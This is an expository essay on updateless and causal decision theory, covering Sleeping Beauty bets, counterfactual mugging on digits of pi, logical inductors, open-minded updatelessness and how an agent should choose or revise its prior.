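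Schwarz rejects the demand for consistency in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He thinks agents control only what they do now and should treat their later acts like another person's. On this view, comparing whole plans misdescribes the choice because it assumes control over acts that the agent cannot yet perform or has already performed. He defends this view using a problem for CDT from the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

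Ahmed's problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | If the predictor expected one-boxing | If it expected two-boxing |
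|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent who trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right. But if it makes that bet, then whether it one-boxes or two-boxes, it gets $50 less than if it had made the other box choice and bet the other way, whatever the predictor expected. CDT therefore leads to a pair of choices that is certain to be worse than another pair, although it rejects one-boxing in the ordinary problem because one-boxing is certain to be worse than two-boxing. Schwarz accepts this result because the agent cannot choose both the boxes and the bet at either stage.

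*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes another way to exploit causal agents, which works when an agent's causal expectations differ from what it would expect on learning what it had done. The bookie attaches a side bet to the act, which the agent values by its causal expectations. After acting, the agent updates on its choice and values the bet differently, so the bookie can profit from the change. Giving up EDT is therefore not enough, in general, to avoid guaranteed losses.

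Dai objected to DiGiovanni's defence on different grounds. An agent that expects its future self to update may not want to commit to a specific policy now, because its future self may be better at working out which policy is best. It would do better to make itself updateless. If most agents do this, agents who no longer update on new self-locating evidence will make most of the decisions ever made. Dai finds it strange that updating could be correct when almost nobody does it.

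DiGiovanni replies that those agents do not update because their predecessors bound them, while no predecessor bound him, so it is unsurprising that something different is best for him. He agrees that an agent should bind its future self, but thinks it should use the probabilities it holds when it does so, which reflect everything it has already learned. Dai answers that someone could treat their failure to make such a resolution at fifteen as an accident and act now as if they had made it. DiGiovanni thinks this would correct a mistake only from the fifteen-year-old's point of view. Another reader doubts that anyone should have such power over their later self, and asks whether we would want our ten-year-old selves to have had it.

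### Committing, acting and building

The two sides agree about more than the Dutch books suggest. Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate choices as one:

| Who is choosing | What they choose | What they should do about Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty on Sunday, able to bind herself | a commitment | rule it out |
| Beauty awake, without a commitment | a single act | disputed |
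| A designer, before the coin lands | how an agent will decide | build an agent that refuses |

The designer and Beauty on Sunday have the same probabilities and can both choose a policy, so, as expected, they agree. Applying their answer to Beauty after she wakes requires a further principle, such as that an act is rational if it belongs to the policy one would have chosen. DiGiovanni says that an argument for updateless choice that assumes this principle will persuade only people who already accept it. Likewise, an argument that assumes his own starting point, that an agent should maximise expected value by its current beliefs, will persuade only people who already accept that.

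The designer's choice also doesn't settle which decision theory is correct. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an agent that attracts fewer threats because it never gives in to blackmail. A designer could make such an agent updateless, but could also have it follow causal decision theory and make it proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. Two causal agents will also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they care about each other's prison sentences. Schwarz suspects that evolution made people cooperative by changing what they want rather than how they reason.

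### Looking for a neutral yardstick

Supporters of updateless theories often say that their agents end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on the environment, the measure of success and what the agents care about. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do much better, but those who refuse may do better if we also count how often each kind of person receives threats. Someone could also punish agents for being updateless, and a designer would avoid building such agents for that environment.

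In the paper on functional decision theory that Schwarz was reviewing, Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz points out that each theory understands "depends" differently. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but he admits that he cannot prove this test is better than his opponents'.

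*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) points out that the usual way of measuring success also assumes that agents should maximise expected money. The Kelly rule, a well-known strategy for repeated betting, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Suppose Beauty can bet a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes. The expected change in the logarithm of her wealth is 1/2 · log(1 − f) + 1/2 · 2 · log(1 + f), which is highest at f = 1/3. The Kelly stake for a single even-odds bet with a 2/3 chance of winning is also 1/3, so she bets like a thirder on this measure too. But the calculation counts both tails bets from Sunday's point of view, so it shows what Beauty should plan, but not whether the plan still binds her when she wakes.

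In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer proves that causal thirders succeed in additive games, but he does not think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano instead starts by representing Beauty's situation within a standard Bayesian framework, and argues that thirders escape Dutch books because their answer satisfies the usual principles of rational belief.

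The statistician Arvid Sjölander makes the most explicit recent proposal for a common measure in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone followed it. Sjölander compares EDT and CDT with a new theory, personal decision theory. He defines EDT and CDT agents as choosing the act that is best on average in their population, and a personal decision theorist as choosing the act that is best for the individual.

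He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as high as any other theory, given two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to maximise.
2. The theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the act it chooses.

Let ε stand for everything that distinguishes one agent from another, and U(a, ε) for the utility that agent ε would get from act a. By the first assumption, each personal decision theorist knows U(a, ε) exactly and picks the act that makes it highest. By the second, another theory can only lead the agent to some act A(d), with utility U(A(d), ε). The result follows because

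E[max over a of U(a, ε)] ≥ E[U(A(d), ε)]

For example, suppose smoking would make 70% of a population happy and not smoking would make the other 30% happy. If happiness counts as 1 and unhappiness as 0, CDT scores 0.7 because everyone smokes under it. Personal decision theory scores 1 because each person does what suits them. Sjölander also proves that CDT scores at least as high as EDT under the same assumptions.

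Both assumptions exclude the cases in dispute. The first gives a personal decision theorist exact knowledge of what each act would lead to. In Sleeping Beauty, an agent with that knowledge would win every bet on the coin. EDT and CDT agents have to rely on population averages, so much of personal decision theory's advantage comes from better information rather than a better way of choosing. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what Beauty should do when she doesn't know how the coin landed.

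The second assumption excludes predictors who respond to how an agent decides. Sjölander acknowledges that this assumption fails in Newcomb's problem and analyses that case separately. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT scores higher whenever Δ exceeds 0.001. The measure that favours CDT in the theorem therefore favours one-boxing against almost any predictor that responds to the theory people follow.

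Sjölander's measure is clear, but it takes the point of view of a designer choosing which theory to impose before anyone has observed anything, and his model does not cover repeated decisions or agents who affect one another. If one extends it to Briggs's bets, a population of evidential thirders comes last, losing almost $5 each, while the other three kinds of Beauty gain a little on average. With Hitchcock's bets, the causal halfers come last. DiGiovanni could accept both rankings, since he agrees about what to choose on Sunday, and still deny that they determine what an uncommitted Beauty should do once she is awake.

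## Which prior to choose from

An agent that agrees to follow the plan it would have made earlier still has to decide how much earlier. The further back it goes, the less it knew, and the best policy under one prior can be terrible under another. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle specifies a fair coin, so everyone starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads. Outside a puzzle, an agent has to choose its own prior, and it may have to exclude mathematical facts from that prior as well as things it has seen.

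### A coin made of mathematics

Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging on the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and pays the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd and it predicted that the agent would pay when asked. To ensure Omega didn't pick a digit it already knew, the agent can name a random number before hearing about the game, and Omega can use the digit in that position.

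The agent now learns that the digit is even. If r is the probability it gave to "odd" when it chose its policy, paying is worth

r · 10,000 − (1 − r) · 100

which is positive whenever r is above 1/101. But "the digit is odd" is a mathematical falsehood, so no possible world makes it true. A reasoner that knew every consequence of arithmetic would have started with r = 0 and would never pay. To pay, the agent must choose from a state in which it had not yet done the calculation.

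One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* would pay when a coin decides the outcome but leans towards never paying when a digit of pi does, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent. But before calculating the digit, the same reader would presumably bet on it at even odds, and committing to pay would look just as good as it does with a coin.

### Deciding after a little thought

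The decision theorist Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way to choose from such a state. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The algorithm resembles a market in which simple programs bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Let Pₙ be the prices after n steps. The agent does the following:

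1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. It could be log n, for example.
2. It uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy. A policy here is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ and returns an act.
3. It picks the best policy, runs the inductor for the full n steps, and gives the policy the result.

The agent therefore still uses its later reasoning, but its early beliefs determine how. If f(n) steps are too few to calculate the digit of pi, "odd" still has a price near 1/2 when the agent picks its policy. It picks a policy of paying and follows it even after calculating that the digit is even.

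If f(n) is too large, the agent knows the digit before it picks a policy, and it refuses. Too much early reasoning also hurts the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. If the agent works out the prediction before choosing a policy, it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this in general terms, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent picks its policy early enough, it does not yet know the prediction, and the predictor has time to follow how the agent selects its policy. One-boxing then looks best to the agent, so it takes only the opaque box and finds it full.

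Sometimes an agent does better if it chooses its policy before learning that it exists. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do that than never exist. If it chooses its policy before working out that it exists, it will choose to plant. If its early beliefs already include its sensory data, it can infer that the creator ran it, and it sees no reason to plant.

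Too little reasoning is no better, because prices after a few steps are close to arbitrary. Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging or work out a response. A smaller f(n) lets the agent pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but it also makes the agent take sillier possibilities seriously when it chooses. Demski has no principle for setting f.

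The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage in which the agent uses still earlier beliefs to decide how to use its early ones. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that more stages give more protection against learning something too soon but also make the agent's choices depend more on the first stage, when it knows very little.

Demski argues that in one case, Troll Bridge, no choice of f helps as long as f keeps growing. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing is worth 10, but if the agent crosses only as a random experiment, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, an agent that can follow this argument can prove that crossing leads to 0 without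 assuming that it has such a proof. Once its early reasoning is long enough to find that proof, it will never cross on purpose. Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works for a logical inductor, and Demski agreed that it needed a more thorough check.

### Paying every week

An ordinary coin can also cause problems if Omega keeps returning. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), the agent pays Omega $100, and a week later Omega asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using the same toss. Omega will ask again every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay.

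With a prior of 1/2, paying for n weeks has an ex ante value of

1/2 · 10,000n − 1/2 · 100n = 4,950n

Each payment is therefore as good a deal as the first, and the best policy is to pay forever. Yet the agent has known since the first week that it lives in the world where it only loses. It loses $5,200 in a year and $260,000 in 50 years, in exchange for $26 million in a world it knows is not real.

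Paying is still better when future money is discounted. If money in each week counts for δ times as much as money in the week before, the total loss is 100/(1 − δ), which is $100,000 when δ is 0.999, and the prize shrinks in the same proportion.

The possible losses are larger when the actual world had a low prior probability. If that probability was p, and some sacrifice in the actual world would bring a gain of G in all the others, the best policy accepts any loss up to

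(1 − p)/p · G

For a fair coin, this equals G. If p were 0.01, the agent would give up as much as $990,000 to provide $10,000 elsewhere.

Several of Demski's readers, including Dai, saw nothing wrong with paying every week. One compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Someone who would agree to that has little reason to object to paying weekly. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and relied more on a different example.

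In that example, an updateless agent's prior gives equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update. On Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. If the lizards offer more than that for a policy of refusing, the agent will refuse on Earth, even though it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. An updating agent would stop giving Lizard World any weight once it saw that it was on Earth. The earlier example of No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, works the same way. Demski worries that a prior broad enough to let an agent learn about an unfamiliar world will contain many such worlds.

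Dai objected that updating agents face a similar problem. An agent that starts out confident that God will reward it after death for not eating apples may never eat one, whatever it observes. Demski agreed but thought updateless agents are worse off, since they have both this problem and the lizards. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards an act, there may be one that punishes it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the danger, but did not expect everything to cancel out in a prior that nobody had designed with this in mind.

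One remedy is for the agent to use out-of-date beliefs instead of its original ones. Under Demski's condition of Eventual Learning, the agent at time t chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. An agent that always used its beliefs from a year ago would pay Omega $5,200 over 52 weeks and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because its year-old beliefs would never take the latest toss into account. Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. The length of the delay is as arbitrary as the choice of f in his earlier proposal, and an agent that meets the condition breaks the plan that was best at the start.

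### Priors that can change

An agent may also need a different prior because its first one left out a relevant possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that have never thought of such a possibility, as opposed to agents that merely think it unlikely. On thinking of it later, a "closed-minded" updateless agent keeps its plan. An "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior.

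Their example is the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A policy of always driving on should make him swerve, so she adopts it. Then he drives on anyway, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

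Let c be the prior probability of meeting such a driver. Always driving on is worth −10c and swerving if he drives on is worth −1, so the swerving policy is better when c is above 1/10. An updating Alice would swerve whatever c was, because he is already coming towards her. An open-minded Alice changes her prior to what she works out c should have been before the game, without conditioning on what she saw. If that value is 1/2, she swerves. If it is 1/20, she drives on and crashes, because the policy of driving on does well enough against other drivers to be worth the risk.

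It is unclear how she should choose c. She might treat both kinds of driver as equally likely, favour simpler hypotheses, or consider how evolution would shape the drivers she could meet. A popular proposal, "reverse Bayesianism", only requires her to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses. If these were 0.6 and 0.4 and a new hypothesis gets 0.5, they become 0.3 and 0.2. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility can be evidence for one old hypothesis over another. An agent may also change its prior without thinking of any new possibility, because it has found better principles for setting priors.

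This freedom makes Alice's choices less stable. Suppose an ordinary driver foresees that if he drives on, Alice will think of drivers who never swerve, settle on a c above 1/10, and swerve. He will then drive on, and she will get −1 against someone who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. She could refuse to revise whenever someone might exploit the revision, but if c should have been 1/2, that policy is worth −5 by her new prior. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid such exploitation and also be best by the revised prior, and they prefer the second. An agent that expects others to exploit it, or expects to reach beliefs it would now reject, may want to become closed-minded while it can.

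An agent that replaces its whole model when the model fails a test violates Bayes' rule, so a bookie can construct a Dutch book against it. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2012) proves that the guaranteed losses are small if such changes are rare. His agents condition on their evidence between changes, so the result does not directly cover updateless agents, but it suggests that occasional revision leads to far smaller losses than constant revision.

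Demski adds that ordinary updateless agents may not be stable either. Nobody has proved that an updateless agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure would leave it unchanged. An agent with a broad prior might rewrite itself because it foresees that it would otherwise follow imaginary lizards.

### Bargaining instead of averaging

Demski's main argument for revising a prior is that people do not know their own prior exactly. Suppose designers want an AI to act on human beliefs, and have narrowed these down to two candidates. If the AI could find out which is right, they would want it to do so and use that one, instead of maximising an average of the two forever. People trying to choose a prior for themselves are in the same position.

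A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. Suppose one envelope holds $100, the other causes a loss of $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. The best policy under the original prior is to run the computation and open the envelope with the $100, so the agent does not need to change its prior.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) explains when this reply fails. In its example, an AI's designers give equal probability to two hypotheses about human values. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100, and if they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The AI will soon be able to tell which hypothesis is true. In one version, the utility under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true. In the other, the hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", meaning that the utility under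 each also depends on what the AI would have made in the other world.

| Policy | Own world only | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people do not value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the best policy is to make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. If there is no agreement, the AI does what an updating agent would do, and any other policy must be better than this under every hypothesis. Among such policies, the AI picks the one with the largest product of gains, a standard rule for fair division that John Nash proposed. In this example, more rainbows in either world means fewer puppies, so no change is better under both hypotheses, and the AI makes whichever people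 value.

One reader replied that if, under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world the AI is in, it should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that bargaining does better by people's true values, whatever these turn out to be. That is true compared with updating, but not compared with always making rainbows. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making them is worth 200, while the bargain yields only 100. The advantage of bargaining over always making rainbows is that it still yields something if people value puppies.

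Bargaining also changes the answer to repeated mugging, though the change depends on what happens without a deal. In Demski's 2024 example, Omega comes five times and the agent starts with $500. The bargain maximises the product of the two branches' final wealth, assuming each branch ends up with nothing if there is no deal.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if Omega rewards it | Wealth if Omega asks | Product |
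|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. But if failing to agree means that each branch keeps its $500, as it would for an updating agent, the branch asked to pay can only lose from the deal, so it never pays, even in the single mugging that updateless theories were meant to explain. It would pay only as part of a larger bargain that gave it something in return. Demski also notes that if the utilities under two hypotheses are exactly opposed, no change can increase both, so the product of gains is never positive and the rule cannot recommend any improvement.

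### Whether to let information matter

In 2024 Soto argued that these difficulties are unavoidable. Knowing the digit of pi may help an agent in situations it cannot yet foresee, so the agent has a reason to calculate the digit and act on it. But if its acts depend on the digit, it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would exist if the digit were different. The same conflict arises for every piece of information. If the agent knew in advance that the digit would matter only on a quiz show, it could use the digit there and ignore it when dealing with Omega, but usually it does not know where a fact will be useful.

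Games between agents that predict each other make the conflict more serious. In Chicken, a policy of driving on only if the other driver swerves is safe, but it invites a driver who knows about it to keep going. A driver who commits to driving on before thinking about the opponent may make the opponent swerve. With Alice's payoffs, committing has an expected value of −10q, where q is the probability that the other driver has also committed, and swerving has a value of −1. Two drivers who each set q at 1/20 will therefore both commit and lose 10 each. Both followed the best policy by their own priors, but those priors were wrong about the other driver.

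An agent could learn everything and then decide which information to use. Soto replies that if this decision depends on everything the agent has learned, other agents can still influence the decision through what the agent learns. If it does not, the agent has settled the decision in advance and is therefore updateless.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It learns by responding to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Information should never harm it unless another agent punishes it for knowing something, which that agent would have to do at a loss to itself. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn and can make its acts depend on what it learns. His concern is that it has to use its prior to decide which facts its acts should depend on, and agents with different priors will choose differently and may fail to coordinate.

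Yudkowsky is right if the agent's prior is sound. The agent can choose a policy of using a fact or one of ignoring it, and the policy with the highest ex ante value already accounts for what each would gain and lose. Soto's argument applies when the prior is poor, as a young agent's is likely to be. An agent that fixes its policy after three seconds of thought can choose the best policy according to its prior and still overlook something important.

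A reader proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such agents would have no reason to avoid thinking clearly, and could still pay Omega when its offer depends on an ordinary coin. Soto doubts that the line between the two kinds of information is sharp, and points out that other agents might gain by ignoring it. Kosoy similarly favours using prior beliefs about physics and learned beliefs about logic. Her agent would presumably pay when the offer depends on a coin, but stop paying when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has learned. Kosoy expects her theory to imply something like Eventual Learning but has not yet proved it.

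Demski hopes for a compromise in repeated problems, where an agent can accept some of Omega's offers and refuse the rest. Soto replies that the agent must still either accept or refuse each time. Both points are true, but they don't determine how many offers the agent should accept. Soto thinks that depends on which situations agents like us actually face, so he expects little from searching for a general rule.

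### Is there a correct prior?

Dai is not sure that priors are subjective. He thinks philosophers should work out what priors are and what they should contain, and he would be dissatisfied with a theory that made the choice of prior arbitrary. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists how to make updateless choice work for logical facts as one of several open problems.

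Demski also wants a standard for priors. The most accurate belief about a coin toss would give probability 1 to the side that lands up, so anyone who says an updateless agent should start from 1/2 is using some standard besides accuracy. He suggests that a toss counts as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses with about as many heads as tails and no other pattern that a limited reasoner could exploit. This would explain why 1/2 seems right for Omega's coin, but it helps little with hypotheses like Lizard World, which belong to no such sequence.

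Kosoy thinks the prior is subjective. She developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, which the research podcast AXRP (2021) describes as a change to Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider. She expects there is a right family of priors but no single correct member, just as no programming language is the correct one for measuring simplicity. Agents tend to do well in the universes their prior makes likely, and no prior does best in every universe. She would have an AI that serves a person learn that person's prior, starting from some reasonable measure of simplicity.

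The choice of prior matters more for an agent that doesn't update. Changing the programming language changes each weight in the universal distribution by at most a constant factor, and for an updating agent, enough evidence usually outweighs that factor. A fully updateless agent never applies its evidence to the weights, so even a small difference between reasonable priors can last forever. For example, an agent whose prior gives Omega's reward a probability of 0.02 pays every week forever, while an agent whose prior gives it 0.005 never pays. Kosoy's agents avoid part of this problem because they learn about logic.

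Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, regards priors as mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. Reasonable updating agents can usually correct such mistakes, but an updateless agent cannot. Wyeth found that the theorists he talked to disagreed about how early a prior it should choose from. On the strictest view, it should honour commitments from before it existed, in case someone read its code when deciding whether to create it. It would then choose its policy using only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. If it also relies on its early beliefs about logic, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

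One could instead use the prior the agent had when it first knew the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth asks why the agent should not make its commitments then. The best answer he finds is that no real agent can think through every useful commitment at once, so it has to make some retroactively. On this account, updateless choice makes up for limited computing power.

Wyeth prefers an agent that uses EDT, with everything it currently knows, to choose its future policy. This agent would commit to paying in muggings it expected to face. If it had made no such commitment and first heard of the mugging after the toss, it would keep its $100. Still, an agent that can rewrite itself from birth might make lasting commitments while it knows almost nothing. Wyeth hopes it would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself, and would have learned enough by then to choose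 sensibly. He also suggests not giving a new agent the means to rewrite itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.
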